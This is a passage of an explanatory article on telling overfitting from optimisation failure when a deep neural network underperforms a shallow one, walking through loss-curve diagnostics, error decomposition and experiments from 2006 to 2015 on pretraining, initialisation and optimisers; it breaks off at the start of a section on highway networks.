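# Overfitting or optimisation failure: using training and test loss curves to explain why a deep network does worse than a shallow one

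## The two failures and what loss curves show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. The function works in successive stages, called layers, and a deep network has many layers. Extra layers let a network represent more complicated functions, but a deeper network sometimes makes more mistakes on new examples than a shallower one.

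A deep network can do worse than a shallow one because of overfitting or optimisation failure. In overfitting, the deeper network has fitted features of its particular training examples, including noise, that do not hold for new data. In optimisation failure, training has ended at a clearly worse fit than the same network could represent. An engineer who suspects overfitting gathers more data, shrinks the network or adds a penalty that keeps its weights small. But shrinking the network or penalising its weights makes the training examples harder to fit, so neither helps a network that already fits them badly. Optimisation failure calls instead for a different training procedure, different starting weights or a different arrangement of the layers.

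### Networks, layers and gradient descent

Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a further list of weights (the biases) and passes every entry of the result through a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With $\rho$ for the non-linear function, $A$ for the matrices and $b$ for the biases, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, write a network of depth $L$ as

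$$f(x) = A_{L-1}\,\rho\big(\cdots\rho(A_1\,\rho(A_0x+b_0)+b_1)\cdots\big)+b_{L-1}.$$

Depth here is the number of matrices, and width is the length of the longest intermediate list. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different convention that leaves out the output weights, so its $L$-layer network has depth $L+1$ in the formula above.

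If every intermediate layer has width $W$, one more layer adds $W^2+W$ weights, so ten extra layers of width 100 add 101,000. When a deeper network does worse than a shallow one, it is natural to suspect overfitting first, because the extra weights make it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each prediction, such as the squared distance between the prediction and the right answer. Gradient descent works out how the average penalty $\mathcal{L}$ would change with a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights $\theta$ a short way in the direction that lowers it:

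$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

This procedure does not guarantee the lowest possible loss. For older methods such as linear regression, the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the bottom. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the loss of a deep network as having local minima, flat plateaus and saddle points, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. The paper adds that gradient descent still works surprisingly well, and that researchers believe bad local minima are rare when a network has very many weights. Optimisation failure is therefore possible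 in a deep network, but an engineer needs evidence for it in the particular case.

### Training loss, held-out loss and the gap

The training set is the collection of examples that gradient descent uses. A held-out set is a further collection, ideally from the same source, that the engineer keeps out of training. For $n$ training examples and $m$ held-out examples, each an input $x$ with its right answer $y$, the two losses are

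$$\text{training loss}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad \text{held-out loss}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(f(x'_j),y'_j),$$

and the generalisation gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss. A loss curve plots one of these averages against the number of training steps or epochs.

For classification tasks, researchers often report error, the share of examples the network gets wrong, instead of loss. The gap is defined the same way for error. Loss and error don't always move together. With two classes, a classifier that gives the right label a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both classify the example correctly, but the first usually has a much higher loss.

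Engineers divide held-out data into a validation set, for making choices, and a test set, for the final report. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains the need for this as an information leak. Whenever an engineer picks the number of layers by looking at held-out results, information about those particular examples influences the choice. After many rounds, the chosen network scores better on them than it would on new data. A comparison of depths can therefore mislead if somebody has tuned the shallow network over dozens of trials on the same examples that supply the final score, and the deep one over only two or three.

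Hsu (2020), in *Discussion on generalization and margins*, pointed out that researchers use "generalization error" both for test error and for test error minus training error. The ambiguity matters here because a network that has failed to train can have a very high test error but almost no gap between test and training error.

### Three parts of excess error

The standard way to separate the faults in theory comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Let $E(f)$ be the expected loss of a function $f$ on new data and $E_n(f)$ its loss on $n$ training examples. Their division needs four functions:

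- $f^*$, the best possible prediction function of any kind;
- $f^*_{\mathcal F}$, the function with the lowest expected loss in the family $\mathcal F$, which for present purposes is everything that one network could compute with some setting of its weights;
- $f_n$, the function in the family with the lowest training loss;
- $\tilde f_n$, the function that training really returns, whose training loss is within some tolerance $\rho$ of the lowest (here $\rho$ is a number and has nothing to do with the layers).

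The excess error of the trained network then splits into three differences, each averaged over the random draw of the training set:

$$\mathbb E[E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E[E(f^*_{\mathcal F})-E(f^*)]}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[E(f_n)-E(f^*_{\mathcal F})]}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)]}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

Approximation error comes from using only this family of functions, and it is large when capacity is limited, meaning that no setting of the weights fits the data well. Estimation error comes from choosing a function by its score on a finite sample, and overfitting increases it. Optimisation error comes from not finding the function in the family that fits the sample best, and optimisation failure increases it.

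Bottou and Bousquet also tabulate how the terms typically change. A larger family of functions lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, although Lavie and colleagues describe a second fall in test error once networks grow well past the size that fits the training set perfectly. More examples lower estimation error. The table doesn't give a direction for the effect of a larger family on optimisation error, which is the entry one would want for a deeper network.

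The omission fits their purpose, because they treat the tolerance $\rho$ as a value the user sets. It is often a large one, since a rough fit to many examples can beat an exact fit to a few when computing time is limited. Their detailed results assume a convex loss, where a user with enough time can make $\rho$ as small as desired. With a deep network, the tolerance is whatever training happens to achieve, and nobody knows its value.

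Bottou and Bousquet measure optimisation error on new data, so it can be negative, because a network stopped short of the best training fit sometimes predicts better than one that reaches it. Jiao and colleagues measure the same shortfall on the training set, as $E_n(\tilde f_n)$ minus the lowest training loss in the family. This is never negative and is more convenient for reading a training curve. Bottou and Bousquet also assume, for simplicity, that $f_n$ is unique. A large network may have many settings that fit the training set equally well but predict quite differently on new data, and the split between estimation and optimisation error then depends on which of them is called $f_n$.

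### The difference between a deep and a shallow network

None of the three terms can be read off a plot, since $f^*$, $f^*_{\mathcal F}$ and $f_n$ are all unknown. Training error and test error are available, and for any network the test error equals the training error plus the gap. Write that out for a deep network $D$ and a shallow network $S$, subtract one line from the other, and the result is

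$$\text{test}_D-\text{test}_S=(\text{train}_D-\text{train}_S)+(\text{gap}_D-\text{gap}_S).$$

The same identity holds for losses. In each invented pair below, the deep network's test error is three percentage points higher than the shallow network's.

| Pair | Shallow: train / test | Deep: train / test | Difference in training error | Difference in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training error | 4% / 9% | 7% / 12% | 3 | 0 |
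| All gap | 1% / 8% | 1% / 11% | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed | 3% / 9% | 5% / 12% | 2 | 1 |

The three cases look identical from the test scores alone. In the pair that differs only in training error, the deep network does worse even on the examples it trained on, so memorising noise does not explain its lower accuracy. In the pair that differs only in the gap between training and test error, both networks fit their training sets equally well, and the deep one does worse only on new data. In the third pair, the networks differ in both training error and the gap, which gives some reason to investigate both optimisation failure and overfitting.

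The two differences can also have opposite signs. Suppose the deep network in the mixed pair had a training error of 1% and the same test error of 12%. Compared with the shallow network, its training error would be two points lower but its gap between training and test error would be five points larger, so its test error would still be three points higher. Most people picture this when they hear "overfitting".

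### The textbook curve patterns

Introductory courses teach students to read the loss curves of one network at a time. If training loss and held-out loss both stay high, the network is underfitting. Google's *Overfitting*, a page of its machine-learning course, compares such a model to a product that does badly even in the lab. If training loss keeps falling while held-out loss falls and then rises, the usual diagnosis is overfitting. If both end up low and close together, the fit is good.

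The height of the loss curves matters as much as their shape. Google describes a well-fitted model as one whose two curves have similar shapes, but the same may be true of a network that has learned almost nothing. *Deep Learning with Python* recommends comparing the model with a trivial rule. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common digits, while always predicting the most common class gives 90% if nine in ten examples belong to it.

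The same textbook demonstrates how overfitting lowers validation accuracy. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and appends 784 random noise values to the 784 pixel values of each image. A comparison set gets 784 zeros per image instead. Both sets contain the same information about the digits, but the network trained with noise ends with a validation accuracy about one percentage point lower because it has picked up chance associations between noise and labels.

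Rising held-out loss is good evidence of overfitting but not proof, since it can have other causes. High loss on both the training and held-out data is harder to interpret, because either of two faults can produce it.

### Why the shallow network is the reference

*Deep Learning with Python* illustrates both of those faults on MNIST. In one example, a network with an intermediate layer of 512 units trains at a learning rate of 1, which is far too high, and its training and validation accuracy stay between 20% and 40%. The same network trains normally at a learning rate of 0.01. In another example, the model has no intermediate layer, and its validation loss levels off at 0.26 with no sign of overfitting. By contrast, a larger model with two intermediate layers of 128 units fits quickly and begins to overfit after eight epochs.

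The stalled curves came from a bad training setting in one case and too small a model in the other. In each case, the change that fixed the problem identified the cause. The textbook offers two rules of thumb: a training loss that will not fall always comes from the gradient-descent settings, and an inability to overfit likely comes from too little capacity, which can be remedied by adding layers, among other ways. The advice about capacity is reasonable for a tiny model, but it could make things worse for a network that is already deep and hard to train.

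The ambiguity is a matter of arithmetic:

$$\text{training loss reached}=\text{lowest training loss the network could reach}+\text{shortfall of training}.$$

The curve shows only the left-hand side, the training error. An error of 7% may be the best the architecture can do, or the architecture may be capable of zero and training may have failed to reach it. Another textbook chapter, *Improving Generalization*, therefore lists the architecture as well as the optimiser, step size and initialisation as things to change when a network cannot beat a trivial rule on its own training set.

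Applied researchers often have to accept some uncertainty about where a network's error comes from. In *The Cost-Accuracy Trade-Off In Operator Learning With Neural Networks*, De Hoop, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared networks that stand in for expensive physical simulations. They listed the form of the network, the finite data and the optimiser among the separate sources of error. They used one standard choice of optimiser settings throughout and said they would point out cases where optimisation seemed to limit accuracy. This is a sensible way to keep a study manageable, but it means that part of the error can't be firmly attributed to any one source.

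A shallow network supplies the missing reference. Suppose the deep network could represent whatever function the shallow one has learned, for instance because its extra layers could pass their input through unchanged. The lowest training error within the deep network's reach is then no higher than the error the shallow network actually attained, and it follows that

$$\text{shortfall}_D\;\ge\;\text{train}_D-\text{train}_S.$$

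In the invented example, where the shallow network has a training error of 4% and the deep network 7%, at least three points of the deep network's error come from optimisation failure rather than limited capacity. The true shortfall may be larger, because the shallow network may also have stopped above its best possible training error. That would weaken the bound but not make it false. The bound can be false if the deep network does not contain the shallow one, for example because its designer narrowed the layers to keep the number of weights constant. When the deep network's training error is equal to or lower than the shallow network's, the inequality gives no information about the shortfall.

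This inference needs the assumption about what the deep network can represent. The identity for test error holds for any two networks without any assumption, but it does not by itself identify the cause of a difference between them. Its two parts, training error and the gap between training and test error, are also not independent. A network with random weights gets about 90% of ten-class examples wrong in both training and testing, so its gap is close to zero, and the gap typically grows as the network fits the training data better. A deep network that trains badly can therefore have a smaller gap than a shallow one without being any better at generalising.

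Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) argue in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* that splitting test error into training error and the gap between the two is uninformative when training error is close to zero, because the gap is then almost the whole test error. In one of their experiments, almost all of the difference in test error between two networks was in the gap, though the experiment did not compare depths. They trained a convolutional network, which reuses a small set of weights across an image, and a fully connected network that can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 small synthetic images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images.

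By the identity, the whole difference lies in the gap, which many readers would attribute to overfitting by the larger family. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the general advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones to something other than overfitting. They trained a network of each type in a single pass through five million images, so neither saw an image twice or had a small sample to memorise. The convolutional network still lowered its test error faster.

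## 2006 to 2013: deep networks that fitted the training set and still lost

Before 2006, most neural networks had only one or two hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. In 2006, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues wrote in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* that deeper networks had generally done no better than these, and often worse. They cited work by Tesauro from 1992 and noted that little had been published on the subject because the result was negative. They attributed the deeper networks' results to optimisation failure, saying that gradient descent that starts from random weights may get stuck near a poor solution.

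Hinton, Osindero and Teh had just introduced unsupervised pretraining, a way of finding better starting weights. (The word "pretraining" now more often refers to training a language model on a large body of text.) The method trains one layer at a time and ignores the labels. In the version that uses autoencoders, the first layer turns an image into a list of numbers, a temporary set of weights turns the list back into an image, and gradient descent adjusts both sets of weights to bring the copy closer to the original. The next layer then learns to reconstruct the first layer's output in the same way, and so on up the network. Finally, the engineer adds an output layer and trains all the layers together on the labels, a stage called fine-tuning. A related version replaces the autoencoders with restricted Boltzmann machines, which are small probabilistic models of a layer's input.

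Pretraining changes only the weights from which fine-tuning starts. The loss function and the labelled examples stay the same, so comparing deep networks trained with and without pretraining tests fairly directly whether the starting weights matter.

### Equal training error and unequal test error

Bengio and colleagues ran this test on the MNIST digits. Their deep networks had three hidden layers, typically of 500 to 1,000 units each, and their shallow network had one. They chose the layer sizes and other settings by validation error. In a follow-up experiment they cut the last hidden layer to 20 units. The table gives training and test error for both experiments.

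| Network and starting weights | Wide last hidden layer: train / test | 20-unit last hidden layer: train / test |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, random | 0.004% / 1.9% | 3.6% / 5.0% |
| Deep, random | 0.004% / 2.4% | 0.59% / 2.2% |
| Deep, pretrained with labels | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 1.9% |
| Deep, pretrained as autoencoders | 0% / 1.4% | 0% / 1.6% |
| Deep, pretrained as Boltzmann machines | 0% / 1.2% | 0% / 1.5% |

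With a wide last layer and random starting weights, the deep network had a test error of 2.4%, against 1.9% for the shallow one. Both misclassified 0.004% of their training images, or two of 50,000. The whole half-point difference therefore comes from the gap between training and test error, which most people would diagnose as overfitting.

Bengio and colleagues found these training errors troubling, because poor optimisation should normally produce a poor fit to the training set. They suggested that training had failed only in the lower layers. The last hidden layer and the output layer together form a wide, shallow network. If the layers beneath them are badly trained, they pass on a more or less random transformation of each image, which still contains enough information to tell the training images apart. The top two layers can then fit the training labels almost perfectly, but the features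 they rely on are little use for classifying new digits.

The 20-unit experiment tested this idea. A narrow last layer can't fit the training set alone, so badly trained lower layers should now raise the training error. Without pretraining, the error rose to 0.59%, or about 295 images, while all the pretrained networks still fitted the training set perfectly.

The pretrained networks are a better comparison here than a shallow network. They reached zero training error with three hidden layers ending in 20 units, so limited capacity is an unlikely explanation for the 0.59%. Some doubt remains because Bengio and colleagues chose layer sizes by validation error, so the lower layers of the networks with and without pretraining may have had different widths.

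The shallow network's results are much harder to interpret. Its only hidden layer now had 20 units, giving it about 15,900 weights, compared with about 653,000 in a deep network with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 20 units. The shallow network's training error of 3.6% may simply be close to the best that 20 units can do. The deep network also now beat the shallow one by a wide margin, so the experiment no longer reproduced the puzzle that had prompted it. Without pretraining, the deep network's test error fell slightly, from 2.4% to 2.2%, as its training error rose. This would be expected if the wide top layer had been overfitting, although Bengio and colleagues also found that results without pretraining varied greatly from one random start to another.

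A smaller experiment in the same paper gives more straightforward evidence of optimisation failure. A network with two hidden layers was trained to predict returns on cotton futures from 13 measures of past returns. Without pretraining, it got 45.2% of its training examples and 43.0% of its test examples wrong. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, had a slightly lower training error of 44.0%. A form of pretraining that also made some use of the labels gave the network a better starting point and reduced both errors, to 27.5% in training and 31.4% in testing.

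Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, returned to the MNIST results and agreed that near-zero training errors do not show whether pretraining eases optimisation. They gave two possible reasons why deep networks did worse. Gradient descent might get stuck at a high training loss, or it might find one of many solutions with low training loss that differ widely in how well they generalise. If few of the solutions that fit the training set generalise well, gradient descent from a random start will usually miss them.

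Many different solutions can fit the training set equally well. This already blurred Bottou and Bousquet's division of error, and it also makes it hard to choose between the labels "overfitting" and "optimisation failure". One could attribute a poor test result to the optimiser, for missing the solution that generalises best, or to the training set, for being too small to single it out. Some of the disagreement that followed was about which label to use.

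Larochelle and colleagues also measured how test error changed with depth on a harder task, digits rotated by random angles, with 10,000 training images. Networks trained from random weights had test errors of 15.2% with one hidden layer, 10.6% with two and 12.0% with three. With Boltzmann-machine pretraining, the errors were 10.5%, 9.5% and 8.8%. Adding a third layer raised test error only in the networks without pretraining, but the comparison does not include training errors, so it can't show whether the third layer made the training set harder to fit.

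### Plotting test loss against training loss

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) repeated the MNIST comparison on a much larger scale in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* For each depth from one to five hidden layers, they chose hyperparameters using ten random initialisations, then trained networks from up to 400 more. Without pretraining, test error rose beyond two hidden layers, the spread between runs grew sharply, and networks with five hidden layers failed to train. With pretraining, test error fell steadily up to four hidden layers, then rose at five.

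Erhan and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps simply by producing weights of a more suitable size. They recorded the distribution of pretrained weights in each layer and drew new weights independently from it. With two hidden layers, networks that started from these weights had a mean test error of 1.69%, compared with 1.77% from ordinary random weights and 1.37% from real pretraining. Most of the benefit evidently came from how the pretrained weights worked together.

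The remaining explanations for the benefit of pretraining were optimisation and regularisation. A regulariser makes training favour solutions that generalise better, often with a worse fit to the training set. The standard example is a penalty on large weights. If pretraining helps optimisation, it should lower the final training loss. If it acts as a regulariser, it should lower the test loss while leaving the final training loss the same or higher.

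Erhan and colleagues tested these predictions by plotting a point after every epoch, with training loss on the horizontal axis and test loss on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A network's path moves left as training loss falls. It moves down while test loss is also falling and turns upward if the network begins to overfit.

Neither axis shows training time, which is the main advantage over ordinary loss curves. If two networks generalise equally well at any given training loss but one trains faster, they follow the same path, and the faster one gets further along it in the same time. A network that generalises better follows a lower path. Because the scales are logarithmic, the vertical distance between two paths at a given training loss shows the ratio of their test losses.

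The plots covered networks with one, two and three hidden layers, with 400 runs from random weights and 400 from pretrained ones. At the same training loss, the pretrained networks consistently had a lower test loss. Pretraining also lowered the final training loss in networks with one hidden layer, but raised it in deeper ones. Erhan and colleagues concluded that pretraining acted mainly as a regulariser.

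The plot rules out the idea that pretrained networks did better only because they had fitted the training set more closely, but not the possibility that lower layers were badly trained. A network whose top layers memorise the answers from nearly random features would also have a high test loss at a given training loss, and so would follow the same upper path. Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that the top two layers can overfit the training set if they have enough capacity, so training error can be low even when the layers below are badly trained.

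They had other evidence that pretraining acts as a regulariser. When they varied the width of the layers from 25 to 800 units, pretraining lowered test error in the wide networks and raised it in networks with very small layers. A small network has little spare capacity, so restricting it further tends to hurt it, but it is hard to see why better optimisation would hurt it.

### How early stopping confused the 20-unit test

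The 20-unit experiment remained the best argument for an optimisation effect, but Erhan and colleagues found a flaw in it. Bengio and colleagues had used early stopping, which ends training when validation error reaches its minimum. This is a sensible way to get a good classifier, but it makes training error hard to interpret, because a network that starts to overfit sooner also stops training sooner.

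In an invented example, a network with random starting weights has its lowest validation error at epoch 12, when its training error is 0.6%. With more training, its training error would have reached zero at epoch 40. A pretrained network has its lowest validation error at epoch 30, when its training error is already zero. Early stopping would record a training error of 0.6% for the random network and zero for the pretrained one, even though gradient descent could fit the training set perfectly from either start. This difference in recorded training error would look like optimisation failure, although it came from overfitting.

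When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 units and no early stopping, the pretrained networks this time finished with a higher training loss than the randomly initialised ones, but still had a lower test loss. In another experiment, they pretrained none, one, two or all of the layers in networks with three hidden layers. The more layers they pretrained, the higher the training loss was after the same number of epochs.

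These results remove most of the support that the 0.59% figure gave the optimisation account, but they don't quite contradict the figure itself. Bengio and colleagues reported the share of images misclassified, while Erhan and colleagues plotted loss. A pretrained network could classify every training image correctly and still have a higher loss, because it gives the correct classes lower probabilities. Erhan and colleagues were cautious about the cause, saying only that early stopping may have kept the networks without pretraining from getting close to their final solutions.

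### Training on a nearly unlimited supply of digits

If pretraining were an ordinary regulariser, its benefit should shrink as the training set grows, because a network with plenty of data gains less from being restricted. Erhan and colleagues tested this with InfiniteMNIST, which produces new digits by randomly distorting the originals. The networks without pretraining learned from ten million examples, and the researchers measured error on each new block of examples as it arrived. Training was a single pass, as in the experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues, so the networks had no small sample to memorise.

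The network with three hidden layers still did worse than the one with a single hidden layer when both started from random weights. Pretraining still helped, and its advantage did not fade as the number of examples grew. An ordinary penalty on the weights, by contrast, worked best when set to zero. Erhan and colleagues also measured the error of two trained single-layer networks on the ten million examples they had already seen, and the pretrained one had a lower error throughout. They wrote that pretraining did have an optimisation effect in this setting.

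This is some of the strongest evidence from the period that a deep network can do worse than a shallow one without overfitting a small sample, but it has weaknesses. Erhan and colleagues used only one random seed for each network, although they had found on ordinary MNIST that results without pretraining depended heavily on the seed. The shallow network had 2,000 hidden units and the deep one had 1,000 in each layer, so the deep network could not copy the shallow one's hidden layer and pass its output unchanged through the other layers. Limited capacity is still an unlikely explanation, since pretrained networks with three hidden layers did much better on the same stream of digits.

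Erhan and colleagues tried to explain both sets of results with one mechanism. As training proceeds, the weights grow and the network becomes more strongly non-linear, which makes it harder for gradient descent to move to a very different solution. If so, the earliest examples should have a lasting influence. To test this, they replaced one million of the ten million examples at a time, using ten different draws, and measured how much the trained network's outputs varied. Changing the first examples had more effect than changing those in the middle. The last examples also mattered a good deal, as expected with a constant learning rate. Pretraining reduced the variation in outputs.

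They described the effect as a degree of overfitting to the examples seen early on. One could equally call it optimisation failure, since a different starting point led to a lower loss on the same stream of data. They admitted that the contradiction between regularisation and optimisation effects appeared unresolved, and suggested that the labels were part of the difficulty.

Erhan and colleagues also named one kind of network that did not fit the regularisation account, the deep autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Earlier work had found that pretraining greatly reduced both training and test loss in these networks. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the narrow layer was the reason.

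### Keeping the network and changing the optimiser

A more direct test for optimisation failure is to keep the network, the data and the loss function fixed and change only how training is done. If a new optimiser or a new set of starting weights reaches a lower training loss, the same network could evidently represent a better fit than the old procedure found:

$$\text{shortfall}_{\text{old}}\;\ge\;\text{train}_{\text{old}}-\text{train}_{\text{new}}.$$

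This bound doesn't require a shallow network for comparison or an assumption about whether a deep network can imitate one. Early stopping can still invalidate this interpretation, because if a run was deliberately stopped early, the old optimiser might have removed the shortfall with more training. If the new optimiser does no better, the result is inconclusive, since both may have failed.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, changed the starting weights and the non-linear function. They first examined networks that used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. Early in training, the outputs of the last hidden layer fell to almost 0, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and very little gradient passes to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers began to recover after about 100 epochs, but one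 with five never did. They proposed an explanation similar to the one from 2006, in which the lower layers initially compute nothing useful, the output layer learns not to depend on them, and the resulting small gradients keep them from improving.

They also derived a better scale for random weights. Suppose a layer has $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, and its non-linear function is roughly a straight line of slope 1 near zero, as the hyperbolic tangent is. The layer then multiplies the variance of the signal by about $n_{\text{in}}\mathrm{Var}(W)$, and multiplies the variance of the gradient, on its way back, by about $n_{\text{out}}\mathrm{Var}(W)$. The usual recipe drew weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$, which gives a variance of $1/(3n_{\text{in}})$. Each layer therefore cut the signal's variance to about a third, and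 five layers cut it to about 1/243. Keeping both factors at 1 is impossible unless the layers have equal widths, so Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise

$$\mathrm{Var}(W)=\frac{2}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}.$$

In a network with five hidden layers and the hyperbolic tangent, this change reduced test error from 27.2% to 15.6% on a task of recognising simple shapes. Glorot and Bengio could generate as many of these images as they liked, so the improvement is hard to attribute to less overfitting. On MNIST, test error fell only from 1.76% to 1.64%, and without training errors we can't tell whether better optimisation or less overfitting was responsible. Glorot and Bengio concluded that good starting weights removed much of the gap between ordinary deep networks and pretrained ones. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) described their results with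 rectifiers, which replace negative numbers with zero, as a further step towards closing that gap.

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, changed the optimiser and tested it on deep autoencoders. In his MNIST network, layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 units lead to a middle layer of 30, and layers of the same sizes in reverse order reconstruct the image from those 30 numbers. A wide layer at the top cannot compensate if the 30 numbers encode the image poorly, so training loss is more informative here than in the MNIST classifiers.

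Martens argued that gradient descent on such networks wasn't usually stuck in a bad local minimum. He compared the loss to a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps bounce between the sides, while small ones make hardly any progress along the floor, so the training curve goes flat even though the loss could fall much further. Newton's method deals with this by using curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. It chooses its step $p$ by solving

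$$(H+\lambda I)\,p=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a number that restrains overly bold steps. The solution moves far in directions of low curvature and only a short way in directions of high curvature. For a million weights $H$ would have a trillion entries, so Martens's "Hessian-free" method never writes it out. It calculates only the product of a closely related matrix with one list of numbers at a time, and uses these products to find an approximate solution.

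The next table gives his training and test losses as squared reconstruction error. The older optimiser was a form of conjugate gradient descent that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had used for fine-tuning on the same tasks. The Curves dataset contains synthetic images of curves.

| Starting weights and optimiser | Curves: train / test | MNIST: train / test | MNIST, with a penalty on the weights: train / test |
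|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, older optimiser | 0.74 / 0.82 | 2.31 / 2.72 | 2.07 / 2.61 |
| Random, Hessian-free | 0.11 / 0.20 | 1.64 / 2.78 | 1.75 / 2.55 |
| Pretrained, Hessian-free | 0.10 / 0.21 | 1.63 / 2.46 | 1.60 / 2.28 |

On Curves, the new optimiser cut both losses by three-quarters or more and pretraining added nothing, which makes this a clear case of optimisation failure. In the first MNIST column, the new optimiser lowered training loss from 2.31 to 1.64 when starting from random weights, but test loss rose slightly because the gap between training and test loss grew from 0.41 to 1.14. Better optimisation had exposed overfitting, which the penalty on the weights then reduced.

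The same column also supports Erhan and colleagues. With the Hessian-free optimiser, the networks with and without pretraining had almost identical training losses (1.63 and 1.64), but the pretrained network had a lower test loss, 2.46 compared with 2.78. Pretraining was no longer needed to fit the training set, but it still improved generalisation.

Early stopping affected some of these figures too. Martens used it on MNIST and on a third image set, of faces. When he trained from random weights without it, training loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40 on MNIST and from 55.4 to 12.9 on the faces. The early-stopped loss on the faces was therefore more than four times what the optimiser could reach.

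Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, showed that much simpler methods could do nearly as well. Momentum keeps a running velocity $v$, so that small gradients pointing the same way for many steps add up:

$$v_{t+1}=\mu v_t-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+v_{t+1}.$$

The number $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how much velocity carries over. On the MNIST autoencoder, gradient descent without momentum reached a training loss of 2.1. Nesterov's variant of momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, reached 0.73 from the same kind of starting weights. An improved Hessian-free method reached 0.69. The scale of the starting weights mattered at least as much. In one series of runs, halving it raised the final training loss from 0.074 to 16.

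Sutskever and colleagues' runs also show why a flat training curve is weak evidence that a network has reached its limit. They kept $\mu$ high for almost all of the 750,000 updates, even when the loss seemed to stop improving, and lowered it for the last 1,000. On MNIST, this reduced training loss from 1.20 to 0.73. Lowering $\mu$ as soon as progress appeared to slow gave worse final results.

"On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning" reported only training loss, because test loss depends heavily on regularisation, which was outside its scope. By 2013 the case for optimisation failure was very strong for deep autoencoders. The usual training methods had left their losses far above what the networks could reach, and better starting weights with momentum closed most of the gap without any pretraining. The case that pretraining acted as a regulariser rested mainly on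 MNIST classifiers, where it improved test loss even when it did not improve training loss. These findings are compatible because they concern different networks and different measurements.

The three optimiser studies only partly explained the old observation about depth. On the shapes task, Glorot and Bengio had found that five hidden layers, the most they tried, worked best with every non-linear function except the sigmoid, which suggests that depth was not the obstacle. But none of the three studies reported how training loss changed as layers were added, a measurement that was central to the work on residual networks two years later.

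## 2014 to 2015: training error that rises with depth

He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, came to the question of depth by way of speed. They wanted the most accurate image classifier that could run within a fixed time, and they trained their candidates on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. To hold the running time constant, they had to pay for every extra layer with narrower layers or smaller filters. (Filters are the small sets of weights that a convolutional layer reuses, and their number is the layer's width.)

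Using more but narrower layers helped at first. Replacing three convolutional layers with six narrower ones cut top-5 error from 15.9% to 14.8%. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose true class is not among the network's top five guesses. Replacing the three layers with nine even narrower ones lowered the error only to 14.7%, and some even deeper networks did no better or did worse.

### Adding layers and changing nothing else

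Either the layers of the deepest networks had become too narrow, or the depth itself did harm. To test which, He and Sun removed the time limit, took a model with nine convolutional layers, and added two, four, six or eight more layers like its last one. They kept the width of every other layer the same. The table gives the models' errors on held-out photographs, where top-1 error counts only the network's first guess.

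| Convolutional layers | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 34.5% | 34.0% | 33.9% | 34.0% | 34.2% |
| Top-5 error | 13.9% | 13.6% | 13.4% | 13.5% | 13.6% |

Held-out error fell until the network had 13 convolutional layers, then rose. He and Sun ruled out overfitting because the training errors were "also clearly worse". They didn't report the training errors, so we can't tell how much worse they were or at what depth they began to rise. The rise in held-out error is small, and the 17-layer network still beat the 9-layer one. Because 33.9% is the lowest of five figures, chance alone would tend to make the figures after it look worse.

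Another of their experiments, which inserted a layer of 1×1 filters after each of the last eight convolutional layers of the same nine-layer model, had a much larger effect. These filters process one position of the image at a time. Top-1 error rose from 34.5% to 36.9%. Eight extra layers in a different arrangement gave 34.2%, so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation. He and Sun believed excessive depth was to blame here too, but they did not mention training errors for this experiment.

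### Comparing depths by training loss alone

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, studied optimisation by measuring only the training loss, so that differences in generalisation could not affect the comparison. They used the MNIST digits and networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers. Half of the networks were plain, meaning that each layer feeds only the next. The others were highway networks, a design of their own in which a layer can let its input through:

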